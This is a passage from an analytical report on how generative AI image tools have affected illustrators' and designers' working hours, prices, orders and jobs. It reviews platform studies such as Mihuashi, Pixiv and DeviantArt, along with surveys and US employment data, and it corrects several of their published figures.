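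Two hours became the usual length for a stream after some earlier ones ran overnight. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work. In another case, the artist had only five minutes for a bathroom break. If a challenged commission originally took 20 hours, a two-hour stream adds 10% to the time spent on it, and the artist earns nothing for those hours unless she wins the bet. Most commissions never lead to a bet, but the threat of one gives artists a reason to keep sketches, layered files and recordings of everything they make.

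A recording of the drawing process used to be enough to prove that an artist had made a picture. Recordings lost credibility when people realised that AI could fake the process too, so the community turned to livestreams. But a livestream shows only that an artist can draw well, and a skilled artist may still have used AI on the disputed picture to save time. The test therefore works best for exposing people who couldn't have drawn the picture themselves. It can also do serious harm. One accused artist reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case.

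Accusers won most of the bets, although one interviewee thought this was because people rarely challenged artists whose work looked fine. Shen and colleagues spoke to only three accused artists, so their study may miss cases that ended well for the accused.

In this market, buyers pay partly for the artist's time. If an artist halved her hours with AI and told her clients, they would consider the picture worth less. She can either use AI secretly and risk her reputation, or keep drawing by hand and spend extra time proving that she does.

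### Juniors lose their practice

When AI takes over first drafts and simple corrections, agencies have fewer tasks to give beginners. D&AD (2026), whose report draws on the 197 interviews described earlier, concludes that the entry-level jobs that trained future creative leaders are disappearing. Media Marketing's *D&AD warns that the creative industry is accelerating its work* (2026) explains that juniors used to learn the difference between an adequate solution and a really good idea from drafts, research, mock-ups and corrections.

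D&AD suggests redesigning junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness. That may be difficult if people learn judgement by doing the work. A junior who has never struggled to arrange a page will probably find it harder to explain why a generated layout feels crowded. An agency could let her make a few layouts by hand for practice, but it would have to pay for hours that no client needs.

The interviews reflect what creative leaders believe and don't measure how many junior jobs have gone. Faster schedules may also explain some of the losses. In Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?*, Jeff Bowerman, a creative director at the agency Dept, says the agency has slowed junior hiring because new staff now have to be useful straight away. Dept still has 25 paid interns. In Design Bridge's *Changing reality of entry level roles*, Leo Young, who runs a training scheme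 for young creatives, says clients want work sooner and for less money, which leaves agencies less time to train anyone. If he is right, agencies aren't spending the time they save with AI on teaching.

A web developer among the Bangladeshi freelancers describes the same change from outside the big agencies. He says AI has replaced all the junior positions and that one senior graphic designer can now do the work of four people. He is generalising about a trade he doesn't work in, but his account fits Gans's prediction that senior jobs can survive while AI eliminates less expert roles.

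### Who gets the saved time?

Who benefits when a job takes less time depends largely on how the client pays. Suppose a job used to take 40 hours at $50 an hour, and an image tool cuts it to 28 hours.

| Arrangement | Hours on the job | Price of the job | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, same work | 28 | $2,000 | The artist, who has 12 hours free |
| Hourly billing | 28 | $1,400 | The client, who saves $600 |
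| Fixed fee, more revisions | 40 | $2,000 | The client, who gets 12 hours of extra work |
| Salaried artist, more jobs | 28 | $2,000 | The employer, who can use the 12 hours on another job |

According to D&AD, seven in ten agencies still charge what they did before AI sped up their work, and the gain has gone to clients. This makes sense if agencies still bill at their old hourly rates, or if clients now get more versions for the same fee. Otherwise, an agency that charges the same fee for fewer hours should make more money. Neither D&AD nor Adobe reports the number of client revisions before and after AI, so it is hard to know how much of the saved time goes into them.

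Employers can gain a lot when image tools speed up salaried artists' work. A Chinese game artist told Meng and colleagues in 2025 that she used to make one concept drawing a week and now makes three a day, while "my salary has barely changed". In a five-day week, that is 15 times as many drawings. If her hours haven't changed, each drawing takes 93% less time, but she has no more free time. She may be comparing elaborate drawings with simpler ones, and the study's records aren't perfect, as it quotes another painter from 2025 who supposedly left after 2022. But even a much smaller increase in output would have benefited her employer more than her.

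Tighter deadlines can leave artists more tired even when each piece takes fewer hours. Creative professionals told Adobe that deadlines for pitches, the proposals that compete for a client's business, had shrunk from weeks to days. Suppose a pitch used to take one person 60 hours over ten working days, or six hours a day. If AI cuts the work to 36 hours but the client wants it in three days, she has to work 12 hours a day. The pitch takes 40% fewer hours, but if asked that week, she would probably say that AI hasn't reduced her workload.

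Some of the benefit does go to artists. In Hopkins and colleagues' survey of freelancers, who mostly liked the technology, 66% reported higher earnings with AI. They may have earned more by taking on more work instead of working less. The artists in Chen and colleagues' experiment were paid a fixed amount and had no client, and many of them stopped early and kept the time for themselves.

Freelancers may struggle to keep that advantage once their rivals have the same tools. Sajjad Hossain, a Bangladeshi student and former graphic designer, says freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule never to design a logo for less than five dollars. Now, he says, people charge one, two or three dollars. He blames inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template websites. He has since switched to academic writing.

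## Do lower prices bring enough new orders to keep artists busy?

Hossain says the price of a logo has sometimes fallen from five dollars to one. At that price, designers need five times as many orders to earn the same income. New orders can more than make up for a lower price. On one Chinese art-commission site, orders for anime characters more than tripled relative to other orders after a free image generator appeared, while the average price roughly halved. On a stock-image site that began to accept AI pictures, total sales rose, but customers bought fewer pictures made without AI. Neither study measured working hours.

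### The NovelAI leak

NovelAI, a US subscription service for AI-assisted writing, launched an image generator for anime-style pictures on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers stole the model and put it online, where anyone could download it and generate pictures for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, treat the leak as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects one group and not another. Foreign image generators had been hard to use in China until then, and nobody could have prepared for the theft.

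The researchers collected 197,068 orders placed from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, a leading Chinese commission site. Customers post a description and a price range, artists offer to do the job, and the customer chooses an artist. The study compares weekly orders for *tachie*, full-body drawings of a standing character, with orders for wallpaper, which the researchers thought NovelAI's model couldn't do well. Judging by the paper's weekly averages, these two categories account for only about 15,600 of the orders.

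The abstract gives a 64% fall in the average price, a 121% rise in orders and a 56% rise in revenue. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because revenue is the average price times the number of orders, and 0.36 × 2.21 is 0.80, so revenue would have fallen by 20%.

The regression results show that the discrepancy arises because the figures are log points, meaning changes in the natural logarithm multiplied by 100. For small changes, log points and percentages are almost the same (a 5% rise is 4.9 log points), so economists often use one for the other. For large changes they differ a lot. A doubling is only 69 log points, and a halving is −69. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the changes in log price and log orders should add up to the change in log revenue, and they do (−0.643 + 1.21 = 0.567). The exponential function converts each coefficient into a true percentage.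 For example, exp(−0.643) is 0.53, so the price fell by 47%.

| | Coefficient | Figure in the abstract | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Orders | 1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The corrected result is much better for artists than the published one. Customers posted about 3.4 times as many orders, and revenue rose by three-quarters. Dividing the log increase in orders (1.21) by the log fall in price (0.643) gives a price elasticity of about 1.9, well above one, the level at which a price cut leaves revenue unchanged. If the hours per piece had fallen in proportion to the price, total hours would have risen by 76%.

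### Cheaper pictures, or more cheap ones?

An elasticity of 1.9 makes sense only if the same drawing became cheaper. Zhang and colleagues measured the average price of all orders, using the lowest figure in each customer's price range. That average also falls when people who want something simple join the market. Suppose 100 customers a week pay 1,000 yuan each, and then 235 new customers arrive who pay 323 yuan each. Orders rise by 235%, revenue rises by 76% and the average price falls by 47%, as in the table, although none of the original customers pays less.

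Most of the growth came from small personal orders. Mihuashi separates personal orders, where the customer may use the picture only privately, from commercial ones. Personal orders for characters rose to about 19 times their former number relative to wallpaper (converted from log points), while their average price fell by 63%. That was about 130 more orders a week, so there had probably been only a handful before. Commercial orders rose by 48%, and their price fell by 9%. Zhang and colleagues think that commercial clients needed better pictures than NovelAI could produce, and that they may also have worried about copyright.

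The commercial figures also show a problem with the comparison group. The paper describes commercial orders for characters as relatively stable before and after the leak, yet estimates a 48% rise relative to wallpaper. Both can be true only if wallpaper orders fell by about a third. In that case, character orders grew to about 2.3 times their former number, and the decline in wallpaper accounts for the rest of the estimate. Including that decline is correct if orders fell across the whole site that winter, but wrong if customers had started to generate their own wallpaper. The data cover only one autumn, so nobody can check whether orders in the two categories usually diverge at that time of year.

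Zhang and colleagues report that all their main effects are statistically significant, but this means little because their method for calculating standard errors needs many categories and they had only two. The standard errors, which should show how far chance might have moved the estimates, come out at about 0.000000000000002. A change this large is unlikely to be pure chance, but a popular new game that sent its fans looking for character portraits could explain some of it.

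### More orders, but how many hours?

With 3.35 times as many orders, total hours rise unless the average order takes less than 30% of the time it used to. The average could have fallen that far even though the illustrators in Chen and colleagues' experiment saved only about 17% of their time. The new orders were probably for simpler pictures, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some customers would accept a generated picture with slight changes.

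Suppose the original 100 orders in the example took ten hours each, or 1,000 hours a week. If artists keep drawing those by hand and spend three hours drawing each of the 235 cheap pictures, they work 1,705 hours. If they instead generate each cheap picture and retouch it for half an hour, and use the tool to cut the original orders to seven hours each, they work about 820. The same prices and orders could therefore mean a 70% rise in hours or an 18% fall.

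Artists completed an average of 43 of the 124 orders posted per category each week. The number of completed orders also grew, to 3.2 times its former level, while their average price fell by 39%, so revenue from them nearly doubled.

Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newcomers with AI hadn't taken the market from human artists, and they advise artists to adopt the tools. But a registration date doesn't show whether someone drew a picture by hand or generated it, and newcomers had less than five months to build a reputation.

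The market has also changed since February 2023. A customer who wanted a free character from the leaked model had to install the model on a suitable computer, but people can now ask a chatbot for one. Customers with small budgets provided most of the new orders, and many of them may now make the picture themselves. The elasticity of demand for artists' work may therefore be well below 1.9 today.

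### A stock-image site that admitted AI

Stock-image sites license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large one that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them. The site still banned AI-generated images showing real brands, which gave the researchers a comparison group. They sorted about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists into 1,841 small markets, each defined by a search term, then compared ordinary markets, such as "tennis ball", with 395 branded ones, such as "Starbucks".

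The introduction to the 2025 paper also reports log points as percentages. It gives increases of 78% in images and 39% in sales, but the regressions imply 119% and 48%. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), published by Stanford's business school, repeats the lower figures. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates.

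| | All | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images added | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Images sold | +82% | −28% |

For every 100 images that would otherwise have sold, customers bought 182, of which 72 were made without AI and 110 were AI images.

The site charges the same for every image, however the seller made it, so a lower price didn't cause this growth. Goldberg and Lam attribute the extra sales to greater variety and better quality. Their study doesn't measure how sales respond to price, but it shows that a market for pictures can grow while sales of human-made pictures shrink.

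The artists who avoided AI seem to have done more work for each sale. There were 29% fewer of them, but they added only 15% fewer images, so the average artist added about 20% more than before, while sales per artist hardly changed. The per-artist figures are approximate because they combine separate estimates. The average would also rise if the least productive artists had left. Goldberg and Lam find signs that weaker artists did leave, since the measured quality of new human-made images improved.

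Total working time on the site has probably fallen. For every 100 images artists used to add, they now add 85 made without AI and 151 made with it. To make up for the 15 lost images, each AI image would have to take about a tenth as long as one made without AI. A photographer may have to travel, hire models and get permissions, so an AI image could easily take less than a tenth of that time, even including selecting and tagging.

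Much of this work is unpaid, since 73% of the images had never sold at the time of the study. When an image sells, the artist gets a third of the licence price, or about a dollar a month per image if a customer pays $30 for ten.

Legal rules protect some human work. Anyone who sells a picture of a recognisable person on the site needs that person's signed release. Photographers who work with real models can provide this more easily than AI sellers, whose generated faces may happen to resemble a real person. In the 2025 estimates, production without AI fell by about 17% in markets made up mainly of pictures of people, compared with 23% in other markets.

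If artists had switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing branded coffee cups, production would have risen in the branded markets used for comparison, and the estimates would exaggerate the decline. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with branded markets whose pictures looked least like those in the ordinary markets, and got similar results.

### Fewer uploads on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post anime-style illustrations and comics that anyone can view for free. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) examined what its users did after the same NovelAI launch that affected Mihuashi, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* They compared illustrators with comic artists, whom the tool threatened less because it rarely drew a character the same way twice. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics.

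Among people who had posted before the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The most productive 1% cut back the most, by about 15%, while the less active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced illustrators with sketches and details.

Fewer than 0.5% of established illustrators switched to posting mainly AI images, although someone who used AI only for a first sketch wouldn't show up in the data. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of the AI-generated pictures. Those who posted mostly AI work uploaded 15 pictures a month on average, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

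The decline was 14.3% among commercial illustrators, meaning those who linked most of their posts to a site where they sell something, such as a subscription, when compared with commercial comic artists. This is weak evidence that AI did more harm to people who earn money from their pictures, because commercial comic artists posted about 12% more after the launch than the change among other comic artists would predict. Commercial illustrators kept up their uploads about 6% better than other illustrators. They may have fallen behind commercial comic artists mainly because something unrelated to AI, such as the return of large comic fairs after the pandemic, encouraged comic artists to advertise.

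Kim and colleagues find two reasons why illustrators might post less. One is that their work got less attention: after the launch, the number of users who bookmarked a given illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics. Illustrators need that attention because they earn money when viewers subscribe or commission a picture. The 30% figure would overstate the decline if viewers who were tired of generated illustrations had started bookmarking comics instead.

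The other is direct competition, which varied between franchises such as Pokémon and Naruto. For each franchise, the researchers divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. Where this ratio was 0.5 higher, bookmarks fell by about another 45%. Uploads fell by only another 7%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI pictures also began to draw characters from more franchises, perhaps hoping that AI users wouldn't flood all of them.

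### Artists who hid their work

Artists may upload less without drawing less. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) studied DeviantArt, a large art-sharing site that launched its own image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. At first, the site treated every picture posted there as training material unless the artist objected. It reversed this after two days, but many artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting.

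Lin compared digital artists with people who make things such as jewellery and dolls by hand, using only artists who didn't use AI and whose work the site had featured. The digital artists posted 21% fewer works after the launch. About 1,500 of the artists also posted on Instagram, and Lin (2025) compares their activity on the two sites in slides with the same title. Digital artists' posts fell by 24% on DeviantArt, but by a statistically insignificant 6% on Instagram. Lin concludes that the artists were still producing work but keeping it off DeviantArt.

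The Instagram estimate is too imprecise to prove that output stayed the same, because the plausible range runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%. But it is good evidence that much of the decline on DeviantArt was a protest or a precaution rather than a loss of working time.

Other sites show a similar pattern. On the stock-image site, artists added about 14% fewer human-made images in the six months after the announcement, before AI images had arrived in large numbers. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports that artists on two Chinese art sites became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. The ban didn't give artists more time, so some of the extra pictures were probably ones they would otherwise have posted elsewhere or kept to themselves.

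Unlike Kim and colleagues, Lin found no sign that non-AI artists on DeviantArt lost viewers, though that estimate is also imprecise. Illustrators on Pixiv may therefore have had a commercial reason to post less that artists on DeviantArt didn't have. Neither study shows how many hours of paid work anyone lost, since an illustrator who spends a month on private commissions may have nothing to upload.

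### Who makes the extra pictures?

Established artists gained orders on Mihuashi but lost sales or posted less elsewhere, so the studies seem to contradict one another. The results are easier to reconcile once we know who made the additional pictures and what buyers were paying for.

| Site | Who made the additional pictures | What customers pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Mihuashi | Mostly artists registered before the leak | A picture made to order |
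| Stock-image site | Sellers using AI | A licence for an existing picture |
| Pixiv | Mostly newcomers using AI | Viewing is free, but some buy subscriptions or commissions |
| DeviantArt | Artists who adopted AI, who posted 55–60% more | Viewing is free, but some buy downloads, subscriptions or commissions |

For each additional order on Mihuashi, the customer chooses an artist, who has to read the description, make the picture and handle any changes. Each order therefore adds some work, though it may take much less time than it used to. On the stock-image site, the seller makes the image before anyone buys it and can license the same file again without more work. On Pixiv, a thousand additional AI pictures may bring nobody any paid work and make it harder for viewers to find an illustrator they might have hired.

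Growth in the number of pictures is therefore a poor guide to growth in total hours. People can buy more generated pictures from a catalogue while creating almost no extra work for artists.

Some Japanese sites have tried to reserve their paying customers for human artists. Skeb, where fans commission pictures, banned illustrations made wholly or partly with AI in December 2022. Morrissy (2022) reports in *Japanese Art Commission Platform Skeb Bans AI Art* that the company wanted to prevent money laundering and avoid disappointing clients. Pineda (2023) reports in *DLsite, Ci-en, pixiv FANBOX, Fantia Ban AI-Generated Content* that four more sites that sell artists' work or subscriptions banned or restricted AI content within two days in May 2023. The four sites called the measures temporary.

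A ban protects artists from AI sellers, but it also stops them from using the tools to save time. Each piece still takes many hours, so artists have to charge a high price to earn a living. Their total hours then depend on how many customers still want a handmade picture when a generated one costs almost nothing. Some do, such as the Chinese buyers who demand that artists prove on a livestream that their work is handmade.

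AI pictures can create orders for human work. Some clients pay artists to redraw generated pictures by hand, which TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* calls "human washing". This kind of job is new, but the same client might once have paid the artist to design the picture as well.

New sales on one site can also replace work elsewhere. A company that licenses a generated picture of a lighthouse for its brochure may previously have paid an illustrator to draw one. The stock-image site would record a new sale, but the illustrator's loss would appear only in data on freelance job posts.

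## Have illustrators and designers lost paid work?

Some illustrators and designers have lost paid work, but estimates of the total loss vary widely. Three studies of freelance platforms, using data that end by August 2023, found early declines ranging from almost nothing to 17%. In a 2026 British survey, 46% of the illustrators who responded said they had lost a job because the client used AI instead. US creative industries, which include film and publishing, have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, though AI is only one of several possible causes. None of these sources measures illustrators' and designers' hours, so we can only infer the effect on hours from jobs, contracts and income.

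### Freelance platforms up to 2023

The effects of a new tool should appear early on freelance platforms. Clients there can stop posting small jobs, whereas a company with a staff designer has a contract with her and other work to give her. Hui, Reshef and Zhou make this argument in *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article about their research on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms.

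Researchers compared freelancers whose services image generators might replace, such as graphic designers, with freelancers in less exposed fields, such as administration, video editing and data entry. After ChatGPT launched, freelance copyeditors and proofreaders lost about 2% of their monthly contracts and 5% of their monthly earnings, and the researchers describe the effect of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which appeared in 2022, on the freelancers exposed to image tools as identical in size. The data cover only the first six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing at the end of that period.

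The two percentages imply that earnings per contract fell by about 3%. Freelancers may have charged less for the same hours of work, or they may have done smaller jobs. Freelancers with the best records lost the most contracts and earnings, much as the most productive illustrators in Kim and colleagues' study cut their uploads the most. Hui and colleagues suggest that clients see less reason to pay extra for a good reputation when a cheaper freelancer can get a similar result with AI.

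*Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, reports a much larger decline, based on job posts on a leading global platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for jobs that depend on manual skills.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found no statistically significant effect on image work. They grouped the posts in another large data set into submarkets by the skills clients wanted, then compared image-related submarkets with those in which language models could do little of the work. In one analysis, they looked for a change from July 2022, when the first text-to-image tool became publicly available, to November 2022. In the other, they looked for a change after ChatGPT launched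 at the end of November, in case the publicity led more clients to try image tools as well.

The table shows the results, with the range of plausible values in brackets for the study by Liu and colleagues.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Monthly contracts of exposed freelancers | −2% |
| Brookings | Monthly earnings of exposed freelancers | −5% |
| *Who Is AI Replacing?* | Posts for image creation | −17% |
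| Liu and colleagues | Posts for image work, July to November 2022 | −0.2% (−8% to +8%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Posts for image work, after ChatGPT | −5% (−11% to +1%) |

### Why the estimates differ

The Upwork result and the null result are compatible. A 2% fall is well within both of the ranges in the last two rows, so a study this imprecise would probably not have detected it. The estimates of how much clients paid are even less precise. In the first analysis, the plausible range for image work runs from a 34% fall to a 13% rise.

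The Upwork result may also be compatible with the 17% fall in posts, because not every post leads to a contract. On Mihuashi, the Chinese commission site, artists completed only about a third of the orders that customers posted. Suppose clients on a platform used to post 100 image jobs and hire someone for 50, and now post 83 and hire someone for 49. Posts have fallen by 17% but contracts by only 2%. This could happen if most of the clients who switched to image generators used to ask for quotes and then hire nobody. A designer could also replace a lost logo job with video editing, which would keep up her contracts and earnings while posts for image work declined.

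The 17% figure is harder to reconcile with the null result, since both studies counted posts over almost the same two years. The null result comes from two analyses, neither of which directly compares the months before July 2022 with 2023. The first ends too early, and the second treats July to November 2022 as part of the period before the change. But chaining the two estimates still gives a fall of only about 5%. The fall would be about 18% if both were at the pessimistic end of their ranges, but that is unlikely.

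The platforms may have had different clients, or the researchers may have defined image work differently. The choice of comparison group can also produce a gap of this size. If a platform has 1,000 image posts a month before and after the tools arrive, while posts for the comparison jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,200, a difference-in-differences estimate shows image work falling by 17%. That estimate is correct if image posts would also have grown by 20% without the tools, but badly wrong if the comparison jobs grew for reasons that didn't apply to image work.

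Liu and colleagues' method can detect a large loss. In submarkets exposed to ChatGPT, such as writing and programming, they found that posts fell by 17% where budgets were high and 26% where budgets were low. On that platform, at least, the early image tools probably took less work from freelancers than ChatGPT did.

When cheap jobs disappear faster than others, hours can fall less than the number of posts. Suppose 30 of every 100 image posts are simple jobs of three hours each, and the other 70 take 20 hours each, for a total of 1,490 hours. If 17 of the simple jobs disappear, posts fall by 17%, but hours fall by only 51, or 3%. Demirci and colleagues found something like this in writing and coding, where the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid. If image work changed in the same way, their 17% fall in image posts overstates the fall in working hours.

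### Since 2023

All three studies describe how clients reacted to the tools of 2022 and 2023. A publisher who gave up on an early image generator because it couldn't draw hands, or draw the same character twice, may be happy with a current one. Clients also have to know what a tool can do before they use it instead of a freelancer. Demirci and colleagues used Google search data to show that job posts fell further in fields where more people knew ChatGPT could do the work. Many more clients have now tried an image generator, so the early estimates probably understate today's losses.

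Some newer evidence is more encouraging. Adobe compared US job advertisements from two periods six months apart and found that advertisements for creative professionals had increased and that more of them explicitly asked for AI skills. However, six months is too short to rule out seasonal hiring. Advertisements can also increase because more people are leaving their jobs, and freelance commissions, such as book covers, are rarely advertised as jobs.

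Makridis, a researcher who writes for Gallup, concludes from early data that the industry is reorganising around AI and that artistic work has not collapsed. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, from the Association for Cultural Economics International, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that artists use AI mostly for ideas, drafts, learning, collaboration and basic tasks, which looks more like a change in their mix of tasks than immediate replacement. Frequent users report both higher job satisfaction and more burnout, but much of that pattern disappears after adjusting for stable differences between people.

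An artist's use of AI is poor evidence of whether she is losing work to it. If a café owner generates a menu illustration instead of commissioning one, the illustrator he would have hired loses that job whether or not she uses image generators herself.

### What British illustrators report

In an Association of Illustrators survey of 549 British illustrators, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. These figures appear in the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), which draws on The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*.

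| In the 2026 survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had lost work to generative AI | 46% |
| Had received AI images in a brief or mood board | 62% |
| Had been asked to copy, alter or redraw AI images | 36% |
| Had faced pressure to accept lower fees | 31% |
| Had been asked to deliver sooner | 27% |

The headline of Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) goes too far, because the respondents weren't a random sample. The Association of Illustrators recruited them through an open call, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, which asked people to share the survey with illustrators, agents, educators, graduates and creative networks. The invitation listed reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of artists' work before the first question, and explained that the association would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government.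 It encouraged people to reply even if AI hadn't affected them, but an illustrator who has just lost a client has more reason to spend ten minutes on the form. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged the same problem in their survey.

Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, calls the increase since 2025 in the share of illustrators who have lost work a rise of 14%, but it is 14 percentage points, which makes the new share 44% higher than the old one. The survey question apparently covers any work an illustrator has ever lost to AI. If so, the share would rise among the same people whenever one of them lost work to AI for the first time, even if they lost fewer jobs to it in 2026 than in 2025.

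The figure can also depend on who responds. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure of 46% implies that about 42% of respondents considered themselves part of such a group. If only 20% had, and the rate of lost work in each group had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 41%.

More than half of the respondents had earned less from illustration over the previous 12 months, and 22% of those said their income had fallen by more than half. According to The Beijing News (新京报), the association warns against blaming AI for the whole decline, because the economy is weak and clients have been cutting creative budgets for years. Some of the lost income may also come from lower fees for the same hours.

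Among surveyed illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over 12 months, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. At a hypothetical rate of £25 an hour, £5,000 pays for 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

Adding up such estimates wouldn't give the trade's total loss, and nobody knows whether the sum would be too high or too low. If a publisher asks three illustrators to quote for a cover and then generates it, all three may report losing the fee, although only one of them would have earned it. Other losses go unreported because illustrators never hear about the job when a client generates a picture without asking for quotes.

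Some clients also pay illustrators to work on generated pictures (the 36% in the table). Corrêa de Brito notes that comic artists in the survey had lost opportunities to AI and had also taken jobs redrawing or refining its output. An illustrator who loses a 20-hour commission and gains a five-hour repair job would appear in both rows of the table, even though she has lost 15 hours of work overall.

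### Losing jobs while earning more

A person can lose work to AI and still earn more that year. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey of about 600 of the estimated 3,000 members of the Association of Photographers, a British professional body. Although 58% had lost work to generative AI, respondents' income rose by 10% over the year. Commissions were falling, so the photographers may have been earning more from each one. The 58% includes anyone who lost work, whether a single afternoon's shoot or half their clients.

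The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports on a survey by Darren Di Lieto in which median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but falling for part-timers. This could mean that established illustrators are doing well while the others struggle, but the same pattern can appear even if no individual's earnings rise.

Suppose three full-time illustrators earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000 a year, and two part-timers earn £12,000 and £16,000. The full-timer on £20,000 then loses half her commissions and becomes a part-timer on £10,000, while everyone else's income stays the same. Median full-time earnings rise from £30,000 to £35,000 because the lowest earner has left the group. Median part-time earnings fall from £14,000 to £12,000 because she has joined the part-timers.

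In a survey of about 300 Japanese illustrators, designers and other visual creators by the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association, 22% said that generative AI had reduced their income over the past year. The most common reason for the decline was a drop in orders from companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. More than half of the British illustrators reported a fall in income, but that figure includes falls from any cause.

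On Mihuashi, companies' orders held up well in the winter of 2022, perhaps because the early anime generator wasn't good enough for commercial use. The Japanese result may mean that companies now find generated pictures good enough, although the two surveys of demand cover different countries and different kinds of work.

### US creative industries

Unlike voluntary surveys, employment figures don't depend on who feels strongly enough to respond. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) finds that US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the last year. Similarly steep and long losses had previously occurred only around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, but the US economy is not in a general recession now.

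Most of the lost jobs were in film, television and written publishing, not in illustration or design. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Graphic design, broadcasting and all other fields together lost a fairly small number. Publishing had been losing newspaper and magazine jobs for decades before image generators existed. The downturn in graphic design is more suggestive of an effect from these tools, because it followed several stable years.

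Politano is cautious about blaming AI, because Hollywood companies have also been merging, producers have moved work abroad, and audiences spend more time watching independent creators on social media. It is also hard to tell which media companies have replaced people with AI, because they keep quiet about using it, partly to avoid a public backlash and partly because admitting it could weaken their copyright claims.

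He thinks the clearest evidence of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment continues to grow. A generated picture can't replace the performers at a concert. This is an informal version of the difference-in-differences comparison, with in-person entertainment as the unaffected group.

Comparing digital with in-person work helps rule out a weak economy, which would probably hurt concert venues too. It is much less useful for separating the effect of AI from those of offshoring and social media. A studio can move animation work abroad, but a concert in Chicago has to be performed there, and social media competes more directly with television than with live music. Both would produce the same contrast even if nobody used AI.

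In-person entertainment may also have grown because artists lost income elsewhere. Politano recalls that musicians came to rely more on tours and merchandise after file-sharing and then streaming cut the income from recorded music. If digital artists respond in the same way, their losses account for some of the growth in the comparison group. Illustrators have fewer such opportunities, although The Daily Cartoonist quotes Di Lieto as saying that many still earn a good income by selling prints and other products online and at conventions.

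An industry's job count is also an imperfect measure of artists' employment. It includes a film studio's accountants and leaves out a graphic designer who works for a bank. US industry counts generally come from employers' payrolls, which leave out self-employed illustrators. A publisher that stops commissioning covers could put several freelancers out of work without changing the count.

### Fewer jobs without shorter hours

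Even a perfect count of working artists wouldn't measure how many hours they work. Suppose an animation studio employs 40 artists for 40 hours a week each, and an image tool then reduces the work the studio needs by a quarter. The table shows three ways the studio could respond.

| | Artists | Weekly hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Lay off a quarter of the staff | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
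| Shorten everyone's week | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Lay off more, with overtime for the rest | 25 | 48 | 1,200 |

Total hours fall by 25% in every row, but average weekly hours may stay the same, fall or rise. An artist in the last row could truthfully say that AI had lengthened her working week, even though 15 of her former colleagues no longer had work there.

Employers often have good reasons to choose layoffs over a shorter week. Each artist needs a computer, software licences and a manager's time, which cost nearly as much for 30 hours a week as for 40. A smaller team also spends less time handing work over. A studio that automates only colouring no longer needs a full-time colourist, but it still needs its storyboard artists all week.

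Freelancers are more likely to fall into the third row. An illustrator whose commissions drop from eight a month to six hasn't been laid off and still calls herself an illustrator, so a count of people in the trade won't show the loss unless she gives up. Payroll figures therefore miss much of the work freelancers lose, and surveys of average hours leave out salaried artists who have lost their jobs.

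Freelancers may also do more unpaid work as they lose paid work. Liu and colleagues found that jobs exposed to ChatGPT drew more bids after its launch, with increases of 9% per job in high-budget submarkets and 28% in low-budget ones. For image work the increase was 7%, which could be due to chance. If an illustrator spends an hour on each bid and now needs ten bids to win a commission instead of eight, she works two more unpaid hours per commission.

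## What did earlier machines do to creative labour?

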